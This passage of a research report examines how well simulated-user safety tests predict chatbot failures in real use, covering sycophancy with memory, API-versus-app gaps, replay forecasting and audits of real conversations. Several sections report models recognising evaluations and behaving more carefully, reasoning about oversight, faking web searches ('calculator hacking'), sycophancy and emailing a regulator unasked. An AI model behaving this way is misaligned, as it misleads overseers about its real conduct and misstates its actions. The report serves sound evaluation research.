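| GPT-5.2, with a persona suited to the task | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The simulators generally praised the chatbot and expressed joy more than people did. The most important result for safety testing, shown in the last two rows, is that a detailed persona made GPT-5.2 less like real users in what it revealed about itself. The same happened with the other two general-purpose models that Liu and colleagues tested. A model given a list of facts about a person tends to mention them, even though real people leave most of their lives out of a request for help. This could explain part of the concentration in safety tests, whose personas come with long lists of troubles.

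UserLM did best in most respects, but it had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on. Real users expressed sadness much more often when writing songs and poems than when choosing brand names, and UserLM did not reproduce this difference. Its overall mix of emotions was still close to the real one, so a simulator can match the overall mix without varying between tasks as people do.

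Only 62 of the conversations were about mental health. Most of the rest were about everyday tasks such as planning a trip or writing a job application, so the study is better evidence about how simulators behave than about people at risk.

#### What a matching population can hide

Even a perfect match between two populations does not show that each persona is played correctly. Suppose Marta should be guarded and another persona, Daniel, should be open, but the model plays them the other way round. The set still contains one guarded and one open person, so comparing populations would not reveal the error. VERA-MH's results on disclosure look similar. Clinicians rated 27% of the performances as low in disclosure, 45% as moderate and 27% as high, which is a reasonable spread, but most of those ratings did not match the persona's script.

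Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested how much such errors matter by deliberately breaking simulated users that worked with AI agents on things like websites and games. In each of ten experiments, the team introduced a fault, such as giving the user a different goal, removing the user's requirements or telling the user to approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults. The combined scores were even higher for the simulated users who approved broken work than for the unmodified ones.

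The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the team also chose the faults. More usefully, the team found that measures of whole populations can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal or acts out of character. Testers therefore need to check both the mix of users and whether each simulated user follows the script. VERA-MH's clinicians did the second check for risk and disclosure, and *SAFE-Teen* automates part of it by verifying that the simulated teenager disclosed as much or as little as the scenario required.

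The first check is hard for people at risk because researchers lack a suitable real population to compare the personas with. They could start with the 28 categories that Moore and colleagues developed, since the team has published its labelling tool and the results for the 19 users. Applying the tool to simulated conversations would show how much more often the personas voice delusions, affection or thoughts of harm than those users did, but all 19 had already come to harm. Researchers also need to compare the personas with people who brought similar beliefs or troubles to a chatbot and were all right afterwards, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of those conversations.

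## What changes when memory, safeguards and signs of testing differ from real use

Even if testers had those records and used them to build a simulated Marta whom nobody could tell apart from a real woman in her position, the test could still give the wrong answer. The chatbot would have no memory of past conversations with her, would probably run without the real product's safeguards, and might detect that she was part of a test. The judge might also have too little information about her to recognize which replies would be dangerous for her.

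### Memory and personal context

Most simulated conversations start with no history. A real user's chatbot may have access to months of earlier conversations, or to a short profile that the product compiles from them and gives the model with each new message. If a user once said that her colleagues had forced her out, the profile may include this, and the chatbot may treat it as fact the next time she mentions work.

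*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such context makes a chatbot more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, for whatever they would normally ask one. Each student sent 90 messages on average, in one continuous conversation. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

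Each model answered without any context, after a student's real conversation, and with a memory profile distilled from that conversation. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
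| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Jain and colleagues conclude that tests without context may significantly underestimate sycophancy. Their results for four of the five models fit that conclusion, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Models given a memory profile were also told to personalise their replies, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. They also had to build the profiles themselves, because companies do not open their memory systems to outside testing. Synthetic chats unrelated to the student raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models, so part of the increase may come from any long conversation beforehand.

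A larger study by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate these explanations. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented person and meant to get the model to agree. They counted agreement as a failure only when the person's claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the failure rate for every model, by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile had little effect, and a long conversation about unrelated maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points.

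The last result conflicts with Jain and colleagues' finding on unrelated chats. The two teams used different models and definitions of sycophancy. Llama 4 Scout, one of the three models in the earlier result, also produced gibberish after so many of the unrelated chats that the team excluded more than half of them. The Meta study is therefore better evidence that what the chatbot remembers matters more than how much text precedes the question. However, its profiles and messages were synthetic, and the effect shrank to 2.4 points when the long unrelated conversation came between the profile and the message.

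Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked at two possible causes of sycophancy in training. In three datasets of human ratings, people only slightly preferred the more agreeable reply, and the preference was often clearest where agreement was appropriate. In another experiment, a language model graded a small model's replies during training. The small model ended up agreeing inappropriately 3.0 points more often when the grading instructions stressed values such as supportiveness than when they stressed the opposite values. A simulated-user test uses the trained model, so it already includes any sycophancy that comes from training and misses only what the user's profile and history add.

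Memory could also make a chatbot safer. A record that Marta talked about suicide last month would give it more reason to ask what she means when she says nobody would notice if she didn't get up. Neither study tested whether models recognised danger better with context. So a test without memory probably understates how often a chatbot agrees when it shouldn't, but might overstate how often it misses a warning sign.

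### What the judge knows

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event, and it recommends regular exercise and eating somewhat less. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A judge who sees only the question and the answer has no reason to mark the answer down.

The example comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money that any of these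 clients might have asked. Another model, o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once with each client's profile.

Without a profile, the health advice scored 5.0 or 5.1 ("safe"), depending on the model. The same advice scored 2.8–3.0 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. Scores for financial advice fell from 4.6–5.0 to 2.9–3.2. For clients with low vulnerability, scores were slightly higher than without a profile.

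A judge that is not given the user's profile in effect scores each answer as if for an average user. If most users are less vulnerable than that, the overall score may be about right or even too harsh, even though it greatly understates how bad the advice is for the people most likely to be harmed. Adding more questions to the test would not correct this, because the judge would still score every answer for an average user.

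Real users might give the chatbot some of this information themselves. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to the question. They chose the facts either because users said they would probably mention them or because professionals considered them important for safety. The scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores from a judge without a profile. The improvement is some evidence that a chatbot with a good memory would give vulnerable people safer advice.

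The researchers did not compare the judge's scores with those of doctors or financial advisers. A language model that has just read an alarming profile might mark an answer down more than a professional would, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the size of the two-point drop. The score is also closer to an estimate of the risk of harm than a judgment of the chatbot's behavior. In the first experiment the chatbot knew nothing about the client, so whether it was at fault for a low-scoring answer depends on whether it should have asked before giving advice.

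Testers can avoid much of this problem with simulated users because they wrote the personas and can show them to the judge. But a judge who knows from the persona that Marta is suicidal may blame the chatbot for missing something she never hinted at. Scoring each conversation twice, with and without showing the judge the persona, would show how many failures the chatbot could have avoided with what it knew.

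### The developer interface and the consumer product

Automated tests usually access a model through its API, without the consumer product's filters, crisis notices and age settings. They also leave out the product's system prompt, the hidden standing instructions given to the model. Some products pass sensitive conversations to a different model.

An API test can overstate risk because it counts dangerous replies that the product would have blocked and leaves out the hotline notice that might have appeared alongside a poor reply. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens on teenagers' accounts for this reason.

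*LLM Spirals of Delusion* offers the most direct comparison of the ChatGPT app and the API using simulated users. Research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the replies back. The same simulated user also talked to the matching models through the API. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each had 14 conversations of 20 turns in each setting. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

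With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and reversed, with slightly more harmful behaviour in the app. An API test would therefore have overstated the risk from the earlier model and slightly understated the risk from GPT-5. The assistants used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which left out memory, so even the app results did not fully match ordinary use.

Larger comparisons using single questions confirm that the direction of the difference varies. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the app and the API. In one of their nine tests, they gave each model two versions of a personal dispute with the blame reversed, and counted the model as sycophantic if it sided with the person telling the story both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse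 on this test in the app than through the API, and the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash did 19.0 points worse. An API test would therefore have understated how sycophantic these two products were for users.

System prompts do not seem to explain the differences. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to their API requests, the average gap across all the tests fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Those versions may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also couldn't confirm that a company ran exactly the same model in both places, so some of the gap may be unrelated to safeguards.

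*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) also found mixed results when it scored how much chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

#### One message sent three ways

The type of failure matters too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, took one message from an upset person who had been hurt in a quarrel and sent it to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. They collected 30 replies from each company's voice app, text app and API. The totals for all four companies were:

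| Reply | API | Text app | Voice app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the user was safe or hurt | 0 of 120 | 55 of 120 | 49 of 120 |
| Told the user to get medical care | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 81 of 120 |

Through the API, the chatbots never asked about safety and always recommended medical care. Most of the apps did ask about safety at least sometimes, but spoken replies did not always recommend medical care, so testing only the API would have missed both differences. Three companies' voice apps gave much shorter replies than their text apps, which left less room for advice. But GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones, and nine of its 30 spoken replies still left out medical care.

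The API and the apps ran different models, so the result does not isolate the effect of the product's safeguards. It also comes from a single message with no follow-up. A chatbot that did not ask about safety in its first reply might have asked in its second.

#### Changes over time

The date of a test can matter more than the interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared its October 2025 GPT-5 results with another benchmark's August results from the same API address, using the same opening messages. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. A company can change a model without changing its name, so different results from an API test and a product audit some months later may reflect an update.

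None of these comparisons measured how many dangerous replies the products' filters stopped. Such filters can only make raw API scores overstate real-world risk, but the product can also make the model more agreeable. The evidence does not support lowering API risk estimates by a standard amount.

### Recognising a test

A chatbot may detect signs that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a real person, which would make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes this risk in audits with Petri, an open-source tool. In these audits, one language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the rest of the target model's surroundings, such as web search results.

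Some clues that a scenario is a test are unavoidable because of what it tests. A scenario about a suicidal user, for example, has to include signs of danger. Other clues are accidental, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a temptation placed too conveniently. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a filter to catch unrealistic moves by the auditor. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognised tests by a median of 47.3%, but the rate of misbehaviour stayed about the same for most of the ten models Anthropic tested.

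That could mean that suspicion has little effect on what models do, or that the models still recognised the tests without saying so, since Anthropic counted only suspicion that models expressed. Anthropic reports a similar result for audits of coding agents. With real system prompts and code, a judge mistook the audit for real use in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

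Unspoken suspicion of being tested could hide far more failures than voiced suspicion. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites some earlier audits in which certain models voiced suspicion in up to 21% of cases. If a model behaved perfectly in that 21%, and those conversations would otherwise have had the same failure rate as the rest, a measured failure rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 10% ÷ 0.79, or about 12.7%. But if the model silently recognises nearly every test and behaves perfectly when it does, the measured rate puts no upper limit on the true one.

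Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to detect this hidden recognition by showing a model one complete audit and one real conversation and asking which was more realistic. GPT-5.5 chose the audit 1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. But identifying the audit in a pair when asked is much easier than becoming suspicious in the middle of a conversation, so these figures probably overstate how often the models noticed they were being tested.

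The team then made the audits more lifelike. The auditor drafted four versions of each move, a copy of the target model criticised them and suggested improvements, and the auditor used the version the copy found most realistic. Across 149 scenarios of up to 30 turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit as more realistic in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%, up from 1%. Expressed suspicion fell, though GPT-5.5 had shown little to begin with. Concerning behaviour decreased in GPT-5.5 but increased in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as one would expect if the older audits had made the models more cautious.

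The content of the audits also changed, which makes both results harder to interpret. The realistic versions were longer and more gradual, with fewer blunt requests for something harmful. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, in contrived situations where it could not reach a human. The realistic audits left those situations out. The Claude models became more likely to give way to a sympathetic user who objected once to their assessment. A likeable simulated user who gently disagrees may therefore expose a failure that an obviously manipulative one does not. This result doesn't show how much of the change came from reduced suspicion.

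#### What gives a simulated user away

Better-written messages may not be enough to stop a model from recognising a test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave a Petri auditor a tool for writing messages in the style of real users and ran the auditor on five sycophancy scenarios. A judge compared the simulated conversations with real WildChat conversations in which the user was vulnerable or in a strange situation. It mistook the first simulated message for the real one in 47% of comparisons, up from 23% without the tool. The tool brought no improvement when the judge compared whole conversations.

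The judge's written reasoning often cited a crisis that developed neatly, step by step, and a dangerous subject as signs of a test. The fixed schedules of distress in tests such as *Lost in Delusion* could therefore be a clue even if every message sounds human. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it seldom cited a neat story but still cited dangerous subjects. If chatbots react in the same way, they may also mistake a real person's crisis for a test and respond with the same extra care. That would narrow the gap between tests and real use for the people these tests are about, although nobody has measured this effect.

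Replay avoids most of these clues because the user's messages are real. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that models suspected a test about as often in OpenAI's replays as in actual traffic.

| Difference from real use | Likely effect on the measured risk | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has no memory or profile of the user | Too low for sycophancy; possibly too high for missed warning signs | Moderate for sycophancy, though the size varies greatly between models; weak for warning signs |
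| The judge does not know the user's circumstances | Too low for vulnerable users; slightly too high for others | Moderate for the direction; weak for the size, because no experts checked the judge |
| The test uses the API instead of the app | Too high for some models and failures, too low for others | Strong that results differ; weak as a guide to the direction for a new model |
| The test uses text but the person speaks | Too low for missing medical advice | Weak: one message, though all four companies' voice apps gave the advice less often |
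| The chatbot recognises the test | Too low if it becomes more careful | Strong that models can recognise tests; weak and mixed on how much this changes their behaviour |

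## Can failure rates in tests be turned into rates in real use?

If testers removed all of these differences, so that simulated users behaved exactly like the people they represent and the chatbot behaved as it does in the product, every group failure rate would be right. The test's average could still be far from the population failure rate. To calculate the population failure rate, testers also need to know how much of real use each group accounts for. Developers can also look for failures in real conversations instead of simulating users, but that has its own problems.

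### An invented example with three groups

Suppose 99% of a chatbot's conversations are ordinary, 0.9% are with distressed users and 0.1% are with users in acute crisis. A tester simulates equal numbers of each kind.

| Group | Share of real conversations | Failure rate in the test | Failures in 10 million real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 9,900 |
| Distressed | 0.9% | 5% | 4,500 |
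| Acute crisis | 0.1% | 40% | 4,000 |

The plain average of the three failure rates is 15.03%. Weighting each rate by its group's real share, as in the formula for R, gives a population failure rate of 0.184%. The plain average is therefore about 82 times too high as an estimate of how often the chatbot fails in real use. Even at 0.184%, the chatbot would still fail in 18,400 of every 10 million conversations.

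Now suppose the simulated users in crisis were too easy to handle, and the chatbot really fails 60% of the time with people in crisis. The test has then understated the risk to them by a third. But the failure rate across the whole population rises only to 0.204%, so the test's average is still about 74 times the true rate. The test can therefore understate risk for people in crisis while overstating it for the population as a whole.

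The population rate, R, depends most on the ordinary group's failure rate, which tests with vulnerable personas don't measure. Raising the crisis group's failure rate from 40% to 60% adds 0.02 percentage points to R, while raising the ordinary group's rate from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.099 points, about five times as much. For a person in crisis, however, the relevant figure is the crisis group's failure rate, not R.

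### How common each group is

The weights have to come from real use, and companies publish few of them. OpenAI released these estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

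The formula requires the share of conversations, which neither column gives. Someone who has one such conversation and fifty about cooking in the same week counts fully in the first column. A long conversation counts for more than a short one in the second. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The rows also overlap, so a tester cannot simply add them up.

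The October percentages still appear to be the latest available. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but did not update the percentages. If they still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

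Rare signs are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In 10 million messages, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Counting every flag as a case would overstate the group's share, and therefore its contribution to R, about elevenfold.

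### Converting the score of a hard test

A developer can also try to convert test scores directly into real-world rates by comparing earlier scores with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues did this with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The set contains no simulated users, but like many simulated-user tests, it is deliberately hard.

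For each kind of misbehaviour, they took three earlier models and fitted the equation

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of hard prompts on which a model failed, q is its failure rate in real traffic, and α and β are the values that fit the three models best. If α is 1, halving the failures in the test corresponds to halving them in real use. If α is 0, the test score gives no information about real use. The team then put GPT-5.4's test scores into the equation and compared the predictions with its actual failure rates after release.

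The actual rates show why nobody can apply a standard discount to a hard test:

| Kind of unsafe content | GPT-5.4's failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real turns | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
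| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

The ratio also varied between models. For self-harm, it was about 1,300 for GPT-5.1 and about 350 for GPT-5.4. For extremism, four models in a row passed every hard prompt, yet all four produced some extremist content in real traffic, so even a difficult test can underestimate the failure rate.

Some of the predictions were close. The equation predicted 12.1 violent replies per 100,000 turns, against an actual 13.7, and 4.5 self-harm failures, against 3.7. But it predicted only 0.7 replies assisting non-violent wrongdoing, and the actual figure was 11.4. GPT-5.4 had passed every hard prompt of that kind, so the test results provided very little information for predicting a rate. The equation was also fitted to only three earlier models, which is very few.

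Improvements might carry over to real use better than absolute rates do. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it reported how much failures fell in its hard tests and estimated how much they fell in real traffic. For psychosis, mania and similar conditions, failures fell by 89% in the test (from 73% to 8%) and by an estimated 65% in real traffic. For self-harm, they fell by 61% in the test and 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, they fell by 94% in the test and about 80% in real traffic.

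Those figures agree in direction and roughly in size, but they come from an update aimed at these problems. The real-traffic figure for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards introduced around the same time. OpenAI chose its test cases because they were likely to produce bad replies. If it chose them partly by looking at what the older model got wrong, a different model would tend to do better on them even if it were no safer overall.

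### Deployment Simulation

Replay needs no conversion, because it starts from a sample of real conversations. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. Once the new model has written the next reply in each sampled conversation, three steps follow:

1. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
2. The team fixes the graders' instructions and has them count each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
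3. After release, the same graders count misbehaviour in the new model's real traffic, and the team compares the two sets of rates.

Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT's temporary chats and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A temporary chat opened to discuss something painful is therefore missing from both the forecast and the rate used to check it.

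#### How accurate the forecasts were

When the real rate of a kind of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The comparison across all 27 cases is closer to a developer's situation before release, when the developer does not yet know which rates will change a lot.

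Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. Even so, replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. When the team ran the automated audit on that model retrospectively, the audit found the behaviour in the simulated replies.

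A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, and replay was no more accurate than this overall. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a result like this). It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

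The results are less encouraging for the failures that simulated-user tests usually look for:

| Failures per 100,000 turns | Forecast from replay | Previous model's rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate than replay in all three rows. Emotional reliance failures more than doubled after release, while replay had predicted a small fall. Users may well become attached to a chatbot as they and the chatbot influence each other over many messages, which replay cannot show because it generates only the next reply. The error could also be technical, since Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. They have since fixed one likely cause, and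 estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, and they were registered before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. But the published results are based on forecasts registered after the model's release. The team registered a first set in March 2026, before the release, then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts in April.

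Real failure rates also change over time. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its products after release. Any estimate of R therefore applies only to a particular few weeks.

#### Whether models recognise a replay

Replay largely avoids the problem of models recognising a test. The team showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of those in each of six sets of conventional tests.

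The team also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies. They found mentions that its alignment might be under evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. They found "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model was being overseen, in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replays. In the conventional tests, the rate of metagaming ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

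The conventional tests were coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. Many were obviously tests because of their format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. None was a conversation with a simulated user in distress. The results are good evidence that models cannot easily tell replays from real use, but they do not show how easily a model would recognize that Marta was simulated.

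#### A version for outside researchers

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether others could use public conversations instead. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real failure rates.

The average error was roughly a factor of three, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11. That is a wide margin, but the rates ranged from about one in 100,000 to more than one in 100. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with using tools or carrying out long tasks. People did little of either in 2023 and 2024, when the WildChat conversations took place. In a separate comparison using the same data, Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat were right about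 which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat is a poor source for studying people at risk. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The sample is also small for measuring rare failures. At GPT-5.4's real-world failure rate for self-harm, 100,000 conversations would contain about four failures, and the count might range from one to eight by chance alone.

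Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool in which a language model plays the user. The two methods agreed on which model was safer in 53 of 55 pairs. A test with invented users and a replay of real conversations can therefore rank models almost identically, even though their failure rates mean quite different things.

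Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. One is that models that are safer in everyday conversations may also be safer in extreme ones. The other is that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case a good ranking would be weak evidence about rare and severe failures. They do not know which is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

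### Rates measured in Claude conversations

A company can also grade its users' real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user by distorting their beliefs or leading them to judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. Most of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Anthropic or have collaborated with it.

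Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation's potential to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential to disempower the user was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users. This evidence from real use supports the assumption that vulnerable groups have higher failure rates.

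The rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use. If programmers began using Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even though nothing had changed for people asking about their relationships. A fall in the overall rate therefore does not by itself show that a chatbot has become safer for anyone.

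Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure harm more directly. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. They regard this as a lower bound because people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely go back and tell it. The figure comes from real users' conversations, though it still relies on a model's classification of the transcripts.

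The grading adds uncertainty. The model that first screened the conversations kept only about 90% of the relevant ones, which would make the rates slightly too low. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of those given by people, but on a four-level scale that allows a good deal of confusion between "moderate" and "severe", which could considerably change a figure as small as 0.076%.

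### The Ash audit and the choice of denominator

The same number of failures can give very different rates depending on what the auditor divides it by. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work at Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. The users had agreed to share their data for research and may differ from those who had not.

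Ash's conversational model is trained to give crisis resources, such as a hotline number, when a user seems to be at risk. A separate classifier also checks the user's messages and can display a banner with similar information. The auditors counted a failure when a user expressed suicidal thoughts or talked about self-harm and neither system provided crisis resources.

A language model read every conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve such risk. The classifier had already caught 456 of them. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed risk in 80. The conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The other three, all about self-harm without suicidal intent, were failures.

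| Three failures out of | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sampled conversations | 0.015% | How often the audit found a failure in all use of Ash |
| 800 flagged conversations | 0.38% | How often a flagged conversation was a failure, although a third of those flagged turned out not to involve risk |
| 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3.75% | How often the conversational model failed once the classifier had already failed |

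All three rates are arithmetically correct, and the largest is 250 times the smallest. The paper defines its main measure as a share of the cases that clinicians confirmed, which would give 3 in 80, but it reports the failure rate as 3 in 800.

None of the three is the failure rate for users at risk. A better estimate would add the 456 conversations the classifier flagged to the 80 it missed, which gives 3 in 536, or 0.56%. This assumes all 456 really involved risk, which the psychologists did not check. If only half did, the rate would be about 1%.

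#### What a sample of 600 can show

The audit could still have missed failures in conversations the language model never flagged. To check, clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without knowing how the automated systems had classified them. They found six that involved risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

From this, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that the failure rate is probably no higher than 0.5%. They use the "rule of three": if an event never occurs in n independent cases, its true rate is very likely below 3 ÷ n, and 3 ÷ 600 is 0.5%. This limit is valid for failures as a share of all conversations, but 594 of the 600 contained no risk, so Ash could not have failed in them.

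Ash failed none of the six users at risk, which gives a 95% confidence range of 0% to about 46% for its failure rate with such users. The chance that Ash would fail someone in danger could therefore be more than 90 times the 0.50% figure. The larger audit makes a rate near 46% unlikely, but only to the extent that its automated flags caught most of the risky conversations, and the evidence for that is the same six cases. Clinicians would have to read around 6,000 randomly sampled conversations to find about 60 with users at risk, and find no failures in those 60, to show from random sampling alone that Ash fails fewer than 5% of these users.

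Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between three and about 5.5 failures, allowing for any the language model may have missed. The estimate assumes that the model spotted failures as reliably as it spotted other conversations that involved risk. But the chatbot and the model checking it could easily miss the same indirect remark, so the true number may be higher.

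The psychologists also changed their procedure between the two halves of the audit. In September 2025 they reviewed conversations flagged in at least one of the four readings, but there were too many to handle, so in December they reviewed only those flagged in at least three. The change probably made little difference, since the 318 September conversations flagged only once or twice included no failures.

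#### Whether the audit shows that simulations are wrong

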